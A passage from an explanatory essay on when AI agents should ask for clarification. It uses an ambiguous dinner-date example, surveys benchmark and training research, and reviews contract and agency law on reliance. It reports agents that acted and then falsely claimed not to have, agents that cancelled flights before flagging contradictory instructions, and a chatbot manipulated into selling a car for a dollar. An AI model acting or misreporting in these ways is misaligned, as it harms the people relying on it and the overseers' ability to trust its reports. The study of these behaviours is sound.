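The agent should also avoid pushing Dana towards one answer. A question like "I assume you meant the 12th, as usual?" invites agreement, especially from someone who trusts the agent. The agent can mention any evidence it has neutrally: "The calendar has an entry for the 5th, but you used the same phrase in March for the later Friday." Dana can then say whether the calendar entry is out of date.

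### The cost of asking too often

Even when an answer would be useful, an agent should ask only if the answer is worth more than the time and attention the question takes. Suppose reading and answering a question costs the company €5 of Dana's time. An agent that is 99% sure of the date should still ask if it expects a reply, because the answer is worth €38. It should not ask whether the place cards should say "12 June" or "June 12" if a wrong guess would cost only a few euros to correct.

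A question is not worth asking when the answer would not change what the agent does next. On Tuesday morning, for example, the agent can collect the guests' dietary requirements without knowing the date. If no deadline is close, doing such work first also lets it delay a question until Dana is free, or combine several small questions in one message.

Delay can also cause losses. A bank must carry out a valid order promptly and may have to compensate the customer for losses if it doesn't. In a New Zealand case that Leggatt describes, a bank refused to make a payment because it reasonably believed the payment would help someone misuse trust money. Its belief was no defence because it could not show that there had been any wrongdoing. A contract can give the bank more freedom, as Barclays' terms did by allowing it to decline an instruction that "isn't complete or clear". But even with that freedom,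 Dana's agent would lose the venue by refusing.

Frequent questions also make people less careful with their answers. If Dana receives sixty requests a day, Dana may start approving them without reading. When Dana simply accepts whatever the agent proposed, the agent does what it would have done without asking. If Dana always replies but half the replies are like this, asking about the dinner is worth €570 instead of €1,140. The €5 cost of a trivial question therefore doesn't include the value lost when Dana answers more important questions less carefully.

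An approval given without reading also looks like a decision. If Dana clicks "Approve" on an unread message proposing 12 June, the company's records will show that Dana chose the date, and the agent may treat the matter as closed. Dana is less likely to answer without reading if the agent asks for a choice between two dates, but choosing takes longer, so the agent should ask this kind of question only when a mistake would be serious.

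### Acting on a stated assumption

When an action is cheap to undo, the agent can act on its best reading and tell the principal what it assumed. Suppose the venue has both Fridays free and charges €50 for a cancellation. The agent could book the 12th and write: "I've taken 'next Friday' to mean 12 June and booked the venue for that date. Until noon on Wednesday, we can switch to 5 June for €50. I haven't told the guests." If there is a 30% chance that the date is wrong and Dana is sure to correct a mistake by the deadline, booking before hearing from Dana has an expected cost of only €15.

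The agent should also consider whether the other date will still be available. If there is a 5% chance that someone else takes 5 June before Dana replies, the expected cost rises to about €71, because Dana may have meant a date the company can no longer book. Booking both Fridays and cancelling one for €50 would then be cheaper.

Stating an assumption only helps if the right person reads it in time. "Booked for 12 June" at the bottom of a weekly report gives Dana little chance to object. The agent should put the assumption first in its message, name the other reading and give the deadline for changing the decision. If Dana probably won't see the message by noon on Wednesday, the agent should treat the booking as final when it estimates how much harm a mistake would do.

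An action can also become harder to undo when other people rely on it. The agent can cancel a provisional booking that only the venue knows about, but once it sends invitations for the 12th, guests may book trains and turn down other engagements. The agent should reserve the venue provisionally and wait for Dana's answer before telling anyone who might spend money because of the date.

Payments are often the hardest actions to reverse. After the police warned Barclays on 16 March 2018, the bank froze Mrs Philipp's account, which stopped her from sending a third payment, of £250,000, three days later. If the police had been wrong, the bank could have lifted the freeze. Its attempts to recover the £700,000 she had already sent, which began on 31 May, all failed.

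Under Goff's test, the agent should have its instructions clarified before acting on them, with no explicit exception for reversible actions. But a provisional booking can leave the choice open, and a careful human agent might well make one to avoid losing the venue. A company can remove the remaining doubt by authorising its agent in advance to act on a stated assumption when undoing the action would cost less than, say, €100.

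## Whether AI agents ask when they should

An agent will ask Dana about the date only if it notices that "next Friday" has two meanings and then sends a question instead of picking one. Researchers tested language models on both steps in experiments between December 2025 and October 2026. The models often recognised an ambiguity but went ahead without asking. Training can make them ask more often. None of the experiments included people who had already spent money on different readings.

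### Recognising an ambiguity without asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions from a public dataset that labels 575 of them ambiguous. A typical ambiguous question is "Who was the president?", whose answer depends on the year. In one task the models answered each question, and in another they judged whether it was ambiguous.

When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they had to answer the questions, even the models that asked most often sought clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The real gap is probably smaller. Most models judged the clear questions less accurately, so some of their success with the ambiguous ones came from calling too many questions ambiguous. In the answering task, the prompt also told them to answer, which discourages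 asking. The models are old, with the newest from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Su and Cardie repeated both tasks with relevant Wikipedia passages attached. Average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked even less often. They got no better at recognising ambiguity, because the passages mainly made them more likely to call a question clear. Similarly, an agent that can search the company's files may treat a calendar entry for 5 June as the answer, when it is only useful evidence.

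### Going ahead when the agent should stop

An agent with tools can do more harm than a system that only answers questions, because it can take actions such as cancelling a booking. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one task of each pair, the agent has what it needs and should act. In the other, the researchers changed one thing, for example by removing a detail or making two records conflict, so that the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

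Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models handled 81% of the tasks they should have carried out, but held back on only 59% of the tasks they should not have carried out. The pairs about ambiguous actions are the closest to Dana's case. GLM-5 scored highest on these with 53.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33.3%. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28%.

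Some agents recognised the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed it had not. An agent that did this in Dana's case would confirm the venue for 12 June and then tell Dana it was waiting for an answer.

An agent should be more willing to ask when an action is hard to undo, but the models Liu and colleagues tested correctly held back on 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something, compared with 61.8% of those that only called for a report. The study counts a refusal and a question as equally correct, so its scores do not measure how often the agents asked.

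Newer models are not always better at holding back. Across generations, Claude models improved at it by 13 percentage points and Gemini models by 22, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse at it and better at acting. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since this test.

### Asking as a conversation gets longer

One question may not be enough, because people give vague or contradictory answers. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 1,020 unclear requests with six kinds of simulated user. One kind answers precisely, and the others give vague answers, change the subject, contradict themselves, get facts wrong or refuse to clarify. The resulting 6,120 conversations last two or three turns, and at each turn the model must either ask or answer. The table gives the share of correct decisions for five of the ten models.

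| Model | First turn | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 64% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 79% | 59% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87% | 51% | 21% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models increasingly ask too little as conversations get longer. This is true of the Qwen models, but Gemini and Claude recovered on the third turn. Results from different turns are also hard to compare, because conversations with precise and refusing users ended after two turns.

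Several models also asked too often. Once a user had given a precise answer, the model should have gone ahead, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 37% of the time. If Dana has already replied "the 12th", for example, asking again would waste Dana's time. When a user refused to clarify, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped asking only 15% of the time.

Luo and colleagues improved the decisions of two small models without training them. They had each model list what was known and missing, guess what kind of user it had, and track unresolved points before deciding. On the second turn, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 71% to 88% and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 58% to 88%.

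### Long tasks with missing information

In a long task, the agent also has to ask early enough. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at fixed points while the agent worked, for a total of more than 6,000 runs. The table shows the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on a set of tasks that involve software tools. A missing goal makes it unclear what the agent should produce, and a missing input which data it should use.

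| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through the task. The date of Dana's dinner is more like a goal than an input, since the venue, the staff and the invitations all depend on it. These averages come from a small number of tasks, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

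Gulati and colleagues write that asking after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. Their figures show this clearly only for missing inputs. When they withheld a rule in code-repair tasks, agents that received it 90% of the way through still succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% without it.

The researchers also let three models decide whether to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but every task lacked information, so asking in 52% of sessions is not obviously too often. Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score in AgentAbstain, so later Gemini models may sometimes ask.

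Agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard can also fail to ask when they should. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a task in which the agent had to submit an application without some of the financial evidence it needed. In the weaker attempts, agents submitted incomplete applications although they could have asked the user for the missing documents.

Sometimes the user doesn't have the missing information. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a user whose online checkout keeps timing out and who tells the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this, so they couldn't tell the agent if asked.

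The researchers built 64 software and research tasks of this kind, each with five requirements that the agent could work out from the project. GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the newest models in these experiments, completed 64% of the tasks when the instruction listed every requirement and 11% when it did not. The completion rates of the eight strongest models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. In 21 of 100 sampled failures, the agent ran a test, received output showing the problem and changed nothing.

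An agent should therefore ask people what they want and look up what it can find in the records. In Dana's case, it should check the payments before writing to Dana.

### Measuring good questions

An agent could do well on many of these tests by asking about everything. To prevent this, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap in its instructions, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. The combined score, called Ask-F1, is:

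Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four gaps and the agent asks four questions, of which three are relevant and together resolve two gaps. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 50% and its Ask-F1 is 60%. A simulated colleague answers only questions about a specific gap and replies "irrelevant question" to anything else, so the agent learns nothing by asking a general question such as "Can you tell me more?"

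This score counts every gap equally. If Dana's instruction left open both the date of the dinner and the format of the place cards, an agent that asked only about the place cards would score the same as one that asked only about the date.

### How often deployed agents ask

The best data on agents in real use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. In 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

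Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), which is deferring to the user rather than asking what an instruction meant. It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases and to get approval before acting in 11%.

These figures show that a deployed agent does ask, and asks more when the work is harder, but not how often it failed to ask when it should have. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude also classified the reasons itself. Mistakes in code are often easier to reverse than a payment to a caterer.

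The agent's own judgment matters more as users gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, but they can only stop a mistake they notice.

### Rewarding useful questions

Several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models to ask better questions. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task repeatedly and an algorithm makes its more successful behaviour more likely. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents a method called CIGAsk. The model receives a question, often with a table or passage, and can think, ask for clarification or answer. Another model, GPT-4o, plays a user who knows the question's intended meaning. The model being trained makes five attempts at each question, and the algorithm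 favours those that earn more reward than the average of the five.

Each attempt earns a reward for the accuracy of its final answer, and two further rewards concern asking. One depends on whether the model asked at all:

| | The model asks | The model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| The question is ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| The question is clear | −0.3 | 0 |

When the question is ambiguous, not asking is worse than asking by 0.6. When it is clear, asking is worse than not asking by 0.3, so a missed question is penalized twice as heavily as an unnecessary one.

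The remaining reward, counterfactual information gain, measures how much the user's reply helps. A separate copy of the model, which does not change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply:

Gain = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

The algorithm limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplies it by 0.3 to get the reward. If a reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39, and the reward is about 0.42. A vague question that produces an uninformative reply earns no reward. In one example, the untrained model asked for "more context" when given a question about a company's tax losses, and got no useful reply. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly.

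Li and colleagues tested a model with seven billion parameters on 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. Before reinforcement learning, the model never asked for clarification, and its answers scored 0.581 out of 1 for accuracy. Afterwards it scored 0.795, and it asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. When trained without the reward for asking at the right time, it asked on only 17% of the ambiguous questions. When trained without the information gain, it still asked on 76% of them, but its accuracy was lower, at 0.744.

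The trained model still asks for clarification too often for many uses. Only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so at these rates about six in ten of its requests for clarification would be about questions that were already clear.

### A separate model that asks the questions

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of an agent. After each of the agent's actions, this "clarifier" reads the conversation and the action's result, then either writes a question for the user or writes nothing.

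Its reward also measures information gain, but about the user's whole goal rather than a single answer. The reward is the increase in the probability the model assigns to the text of the true goal after the exchange with the user. Asking nothing gets zero reward, so a distracting question that makes the true goal seem less probable is worse than no question. In training, the simulated user reveals information only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise the clarifier could get rewards by asking generic ones.

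The researchers trained the clarifier on customer-service tasks for a shop, then tested it with five different agents on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. The clarifier asked about 1.2 questions per task and added only 0.3 steps overall. A larger model without this training asked twice as many questions, and average success fell slightly, to 23.0%.

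The gain is modest, partly because the agents often could not do the job even with full information. One agent succeeded on 18% of tasks when given the user's complete intentions at the start, and on 17.8% with the clarifier. Deng and colleagues also found that success rose as they allowed more questions, then levelled off or fell.

In this method, the clarifier scores its own questions as it learns. Li and colleagues tried something similar with CIGAsk, and accuracy fell from 0.795 to 0.607. In Deng and colleagues' work, rewards rose steadily during training, so the risk of self-scoring may depend on the task, but a fixed scorer seems safer.

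### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

An agent can be nearly certain that the venue will accept a booking for 12 June without knowing whether Dana wants that date. A single confidence score would not show which of the two it is unsure about. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has agents report two numbers before each action. Request uncertainty runs from 0, when the instruction is complete, to 1, when critical details are missing. Action confidence is the agent's confidence that its next step will help. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification.

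This method uses only a prompt, without any training. Matsnev tested it with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked details. On the household tasks, the method improved the balance of precision and recall by 73% over a prompt with a single confidence score, and by 36% over one that also kept a record of past scores.

These gains are less impressive when compared with the simple rule of always asking. If half the tasks lack details, that rule has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives a combined score of 0.67. The new prompt averaged 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks. GPT-5.1 did especially badly at shopping, where it asked for details on only about one in ten of the incomplete requests.

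The extra reporting also seems to distract agents from their work. The average success rate across all the tests fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with the new one. Matsnev found that agents sometimes wrote at length about whether a request was complete and then gave little thought to what to do.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments have one user, who has one hidden intention and replies whenever the agent asks. Dana might be on a plane and unable to reply, or might have had no particular Friday in mind. ClarifyMT-Bench, however, includes users who contradict themselves or refuse to answer, and the users in the payment-retry experiment do not know everything their task requires.

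None of these tests includes people who have already acted on different readings of the instruction. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* compares its own test with 13 others on six features, such as whether the instruction may mislead and whether the user sees the consequences of bad work, but none of the six covers other people's reliance on the instruction.

It is therefore unknown how the two payments would affect an agent's decision to ask. They might make the agent more likely to ask, because they make the ambiguity obvious. They might also make it less likely to ask if it treats the €2,600 for flights as evidence that Dana meant 5 June, just as retrieved passages made models more willing to answer.

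CIGAsk's training penalty for a missed question is 0.3 whether the mistake would cost €5 or €5,000. Deng and colleagues reward an agent for learning about the user's goal, but not for learning that the caterer can move the staff for free. An agent trained only in these ways has little reason to ask the people who relied on the instruction what they stand to lose.

### An experiment based on the dinner

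Researchers could test this with a simulated company. The agent would have Dana's message, a calendar, payment records and a hold on the venue that expires at 17:00, and it could write to Dana, the caterer, the sales lead and the venue. The files would show that Dana has written "next Friday" on ten earlier Mondays and meant Friday of the following week seven times, which suggests a 70% chance that Dana now means 12 June.

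The company would tell the agent to count everyone's losses. It would also say that Dana is in a negotiation, where an interruption costs about €500 but Dana will answer correctly. The researchers would then vary what the agent finds on Tuesday. The expected savings from an answer follow from the same calculation as before:

| What has happened | Value of an answer | Worth €500? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has replied or paid | €900 | Yes |
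| The caterer and sales lead have replied with different dates but paid nothing | €900 | Yes |
| Only the caterer has paid | €360 | No |
| Only the sales lead has paid | €280 | No |
| Both have paid | €1,140 | Yes |
| Both have paid, and the flights cost €5,000 | €0 | No |

The pattern of an agent's questions would show what rule it follows in practice. An agent that weighs costs would ask in three of the six situations. One that always clarifies a visible ambiguity when there is time, as Lord Justice Robert Goff recommended, would ask in all six. One that treats any payment as a warning sign would ask more often when only the caterer has paid than when nobody has, even though the answer is worth less in that case.

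A test could separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of spending by comparing the situation where two people disagree but have paid nothing with the one where both have paid. Each situation also needs a version in which Dana writes "Friday 12 June". An agent that asks which date Dana meant in that version is asking unnecessarily.

The researchers should mainly measure the money lost. When both the caterer and the sales lead have paid, not asking costs €640 more on average than asking, because the answer is worth €1,140 and the interruption costs €500. The researchers should also record whether the agent confirmed the venue before asking, whether its question named both dates and both payments, and whether it asked the caterer and the sales lead about refunds. The simulated caterer should spend more money if a careless message from the agent suggests that 12 June is settled.

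Further runs could make the case more realistic. Dana could fail to reply by 16:30, or admit to having had no date in mind. In some runs the agent could learn of the payments from its inbox, and in others only by searching the accounts. Comparing these runs would show whether the agent checks if people have relied on a reading, or only responds when it is shown that they have.

The researchers should vary the names, sums and ambiguous phrases, because repeating one story would mostly measure how a model responds to that story. They would need about 170 different stories for each situation to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in asking from 50% to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level. They should also give some of the stories to experienced human assistants, since nobody has measured how often people ask in these situations either.

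## What is owed to people who relied

Dana's answer would settle the date of the dinner, but it would not recover the caterer's €1,800 or the sales lead's €2,600. Courts apply several doctrines to people who spend money because of what someone else said or let them believe. An AI agent cannot decide a legal claim, but these doctrines can help it judge whose losses the company may have to bear and what to say to the people who have paid.

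### Promissory estoppel

In American law, a promise usually binds only if the other side gives something in exchange. This rule can be harsh, as in the Alabama case *Kirksey v. Kirksey*. In 1840 a man wrote to his brother's widow that if she came to see him, he would let her have a place to raise her family. She left her home and moved sixty or seventy miles with her children. After two years he moved her to an uncomfortable house in the woods, and later made her leave that too. A jury awarded her $200, but the appeal court reversed the verdict because it regarded his promise as a gift, not part of a bargain.

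Promissory estoppel gives people like her a claim. Under section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, a promise binds if the person who made it should reasonably have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and only enforcing it can avoid injustice. The court may limit the remedy "as justice requires".

The caterer would first have to show that Dana's message contained a promise. The message was an instruction to the agent, but Dana copied in the caterer, who could fairly take it to mean that the company would want food and staff on the new date. It would be harder to show which date the company promised. Section 90 has no rule for choosing between readings, so the caterer would have to show that Dana should have expected a caterer to read the message as 12 June and pay for staff.

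Later conduct can help make a vague promise definite. In *Harvey v. Dow* (2008), a woman in Maine spent about $200,000 on a house on her parents' land. They had often said that their children would have land there one day, but the trial judge found these statements too indefinite to enforce. Maine's highest court set the decision aside because the judge had not considered what the parents did. The father had agreed to the site, obtained the building permit and done much of the construction himself. Similarly, if Dana had sent the caterer a guest list headed "12 June", the caterer would have a much better claim.

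### Money spent and profit expected

A successful claim can produce very different sums, depending on which interest the court protects. *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (Fuller and Perdue, 1936) distinguished three that it might. Suppose the caterer charges €4,000 for the dinner, has paid €1,800 for staff and would have spent another €1,500 on food, leaving a profit of €700. The company has paid the caterer nothing and holds the dinner on 5 June without it.

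| Interest | What the court tries to do | What the caterer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Make the company give up what it gained from the caterer | €0, because the staff did no work for it |
| Reliance | Put the caterer in the position they were in before the promise | €1,800 |
| Expectation | Put the caterer in the position they would be in if the company had kept the promise | €2,500 |

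Fuller and Perdue thought that restitution had the strongest claim to a court's help and expectation the weakest. If one person takes a unit of wealth from another, the gap between them grows by two units, but it grows by only one if the first person causes the loss without gaining from it. Expectation damages give people something they never had, so calling them "compensation" needs further justification.

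The reliance interest can also include opportunities people gave up, although Fuller and Perdue left open whether courts should pay for them. If the caterer had turned down another job on the 12th that would have made a €900 profit, the total would be €2,700. A comment on section 90 would normally limit this to €2,500, because damages should not leave the caterer better off than if the company had kept its promise.

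An illustration to section 90 resembles the dinner. A distributor wrongly tells a shopkeeper that a radio manufacturer has accepted him as a dealer and will send at least 30 radios. The shopkeeper spends $1,150 getting ready, but receives neither the dealership nor the radios. The distributor owes him the $1,150 but not the profit he would have made on the radios. In a variation, the distributor deliberately gives the false information with the manufacturer's approval, and the manufacturer has to pay the lost profit as well. Dana's message was confusing but honest, which suggests compensation of €1,800 rather than €2,500.

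Shavell (2003) does not accept Fuller and Perdue's ranking. In *Economic Analysis of Contract Law*, he argues that both sides of a bargain would usually choose expectation damages in advance. In his example, a buyer spends 5 preparing for goods worth 100. The seller's cost will be 20, 60 or 200, with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. If the price is 50 and the seller owes only the buyer's 5 for backing out, the seller will back out when the cost is 60, although the goods are worth more than that. The expected gain is 13.5 for the buyer and 5.5 for the seller. With expectation damages and a price of 75, the seller performs when the cost is 60, and the expected gains rise to 20 for the buyer and 19 for the seller.

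This works because the two sides can adjust the price to suit the remedy. Dana and the caterer never discussed what would happen if they had different dates in mind, so Shavell's argument supports the caterer less than it would support a buyer with a clear contract.

### Reliance on someone who acts for the company

The caterer may also rely on the agent, for example if the agent replies "Yes, the 12th". This raises the question of whether the agent's word can commit the company. In *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, Kleinberger (2011) distinguishes an agent's power to bind its principal from its right to do so. In one example, the owner of a service station makes Sam general manager but tells him that only she may order batteries. Sam orders some anyway. The contract binds the owner because managers normally place such orders, but Sam is liable to her for disobeying.

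Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. The agent's own claims are not enough. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises*, which Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2024) includes, an elderly woman in Nebraska let her son sign the paperwork for her admission to a nursing home. He also signed an optional agreement to take any dispute to arbitration instead of court. Nothing she had said or done suggested that he could sign away her right to a trial, so the agreement did not bind her.

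Dana sent the caterer the same message that told the agent to move the dinner, so the caterer can reasonably believe that the agent may confirm a date. But if the agent offers to pay for the wasted staff time, the caterer has only the agent's word that it may do so. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If Dana privately takes the job away from the agent at noon, the caterer can keep relying on the agent's messages until it has reason to doubt them.

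Estoppel under section 2.05 of the Restatement of Agency can make a company liable when it never indicated that someone was its agent. Suppose a freelance planner falsely claims to have been hired by the company, and the caterer believes this and pays for staff. The company is liable if it carelessly or deliberately caused the caterer's belief. It is also liable if it knew that the caterer believed this and might act on it, but did not take reasonable steps to correct the belief. Open Casebook's *Estoppel* (2024) notes that this is close to apparent authority, but section 2.05 protects only people who were left worse off by acting on their belief.

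A company can also ratify an unauthorised act afterwards, as Weiss did by accepting Bonas's oil. If the agent confirms 12 June without authority, and Dana, knowing this, sends the caterer a menu for that evening, the company has probably ratified the deal.

| Doctrine | What the caterer must show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Promissory estoppel | A promise that the company should have expected the caterer to act on, action because of it, and injustice without enforcement | The court enforces the promise or orders a smaller remedy, such as repayment of money spent |
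| Apparent authority | A reasonable belief in the agent's authority, traceable to the company | The contract binds the company, even if the caterer has spent nothing |
| Estoppel under section 2.05 | A justified belief that the deal was for the company, a costly change of position, and the company's fault or its silence once it knew | The company is liable to the caterer |
| Ratification | The company's later approval of what the agent did | The contract binds the company as if it had authorised the act |

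These are mostly American rules, but Trans-Lex's *Agency by estoppel / apparent authority*, part of a collection of principles for international trade, has a similar rule. If a principal's conduct leads an outsider to believe reasonably and in good faith that the agent has authority, the principal cannot later deny that authority.

### Reliance inside the company

The sales lead acted for the company instead of dealing with it from outside, so a different line of cases fits better. In *Credit Agricole Indosuez v Muslim Commercial Bank*, the English Court of Appeal protected a bank that had paid on a reasonable reading of an unclear letter of credit. The bank had acted on someone else's instructions, much as the sales lead bought flights because of Dana's message.

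That protection covers only unclear terms. *Fortis Bank S.A /N.V & Anor v Indian Overseas Bank* quotes one judgment that a bank which departs from the conditions laid down "acts at its own risk", and another that there is no room for documents that are "almost the same" as those specified. If Dana had written "5 June" and the sales lead had booked flights for the 6th because they were cheaper, an ambiguity elsewhere in the message would not excuse the booking.

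According to Open Casebook, a principal must reimburse an agent's payments within the scope of the agency and cover the agent's losses. If booking guests' travel is part of the sales lead's job, and the sales lead reasonably understood "next Friday" as 5 June, the company should cover the €2,600 even if Dana meant the 12th. The sales lead's claim is weaker if they saw both meanings and had time to ask, or if the company requires approval for non-refundable fares.

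### When software gives the wrong information

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a traveller who relied on an airline's chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that explained this.

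The tribunal treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

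Rivers awarded damages of $650.88, plus interest and fees. He said that this put Moffatt in the position Moffatt would have been in without the false statement, which is how Fuller and Perdue describe the reliance interest. But without the chatbot's answer, Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute. The sum was the difference between the full fares and the bereavement fares, so Moffatt received the discount that the chatbot had described. The award therefore looks more like protection of an expectation.

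Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, called the Moffatt decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. A higher court could reason differently. The decision is still a useful warning for a company whose agent tells the caterer "The dinner is on 12 June" without having checked. The caterer could rely on that sentence without going back to Dana's message to see whether the agent had read it correctly.

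Not all reliance on software is reasonable. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes a man who persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to sell him a new car for a dollar after instructing it to treat every offer as irrevocable. The firm also discusses a United Nations model law on automated contracting, under which a company is not responsible for an action by its AI system if the company could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew or should have known this. A caterer who accepts the agent's confirmation of a date is in a much better position than the car buyer.

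### Four questions about each payment

The agent can turn these conditions into questions and ask them about each person who has paid.

| Question | The caterer | The sales lead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the belief come from the principal's own words? | Yes, from Dana's message | Yes, from Dana's message |
| Was it reasonable? | Yes, but with 11 days to go, paying at once was less clearly reasonable | Yes, and with four days to go there was little time to wait |
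| Did this person notice the ambiguity? | Unknown | Unknown |
| What can this person still recover? | Perhaps a refund, or the same staff on 5 June | Perhaps a refund or a change of flights, less the airline's fee |

The company might be liable if its own agent gave the caterer the date, even though Dana never mentioned the 12th. It would be much less responsible if the caterer got the date from an employee of the venue.

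Someone can have good reason to believe a reading and still be unreasonable in how they spend money on it. The caterer had good reason to read the message as 12 June, but perhaps no need to make a non-refundable payment within a day. The agent should ask why the caterer paid so early before holding this against them, because the staff may have had another offer that expired on Monday night.

To find out whether someone noticed the ambiguity, the agent can ask, "How did you settle on the 12th?" A caterer who told a colleague, "They might mean the 5th, but let's risk it," knowingly took a chance. If the caterer instead told Dana about the plan and heard no objection, the caterer has a stronger claim.

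The agent should count only the losses that people cannot recover. If the staffing firm will refund €1,200, a dinner on 5 June would lose the caterer only €600. If the refund offer ends at noon, the agent should ask for more time, because the caterer cannot sensibly cancel the staff before anyone knows the date.

### Does protection encourage people to spend too early?

If an agent counts money people have already spent, it gives them a reason to spend early. Before anyone pays, the agent should choose 12 June if the probability that Dana meant that date is above 50%. Once the caterer alone has paid €1,800, 12 June has the lower expected total loss whenever that probability is above 20%. A caterer who is busy on the 5th could therefore pay early to make the agent more likely to choose the 12th.

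Shavell shows that damages can have a similar effect on ordinary contracts. Suppose the buyer in his example can spend either 5, which makes performance worth 100, or 50, which makes it worth 150. Performance is worth its cost only 80% of the time, so the extra 45 in spending is wasteful because its expected benefit is only 40. But a buyer with expectation damages spends it anyway, because he receives the extra 50 in value either through performance or in money. Reliance damages make the problem worse because extra spending also increases what the seller must pay for backing out, which makes the seller less likely to do so.

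Shavell would base damages on the amount it would have been sensible to spend. He admits that a court would need to know a great deal to calculate this, but the parties could agree on a sum in advance. For instance, the company could tell its suppliers that it will repay up to €500 spent before it has confirmed a date in figures.

Without such an agreement, the agent can count only spending that was reasonable at the time. If a €300 deposit would have secured the same staff, the agent would count €300 of the caterer's €1,800. But the other €1,500 is still wasted if the dinner is on the 5th, so ignoring it may increase the total loss this time. The rule discourages early spending only if suppliers know about it beforehand.

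It also works only on people who see the risk, and false consensus bias may have kept the caterer from suspecting there was another date. The agent should therefore be strictest with people who noticed the ambiguity and paid anyway. Protecting no one would be worse. Shavell points out that people would rely very little on contracts if courts did not enforce them. A company that often changes its plans needs suppliers who will act on a message.

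### Loyalty and other people's losses

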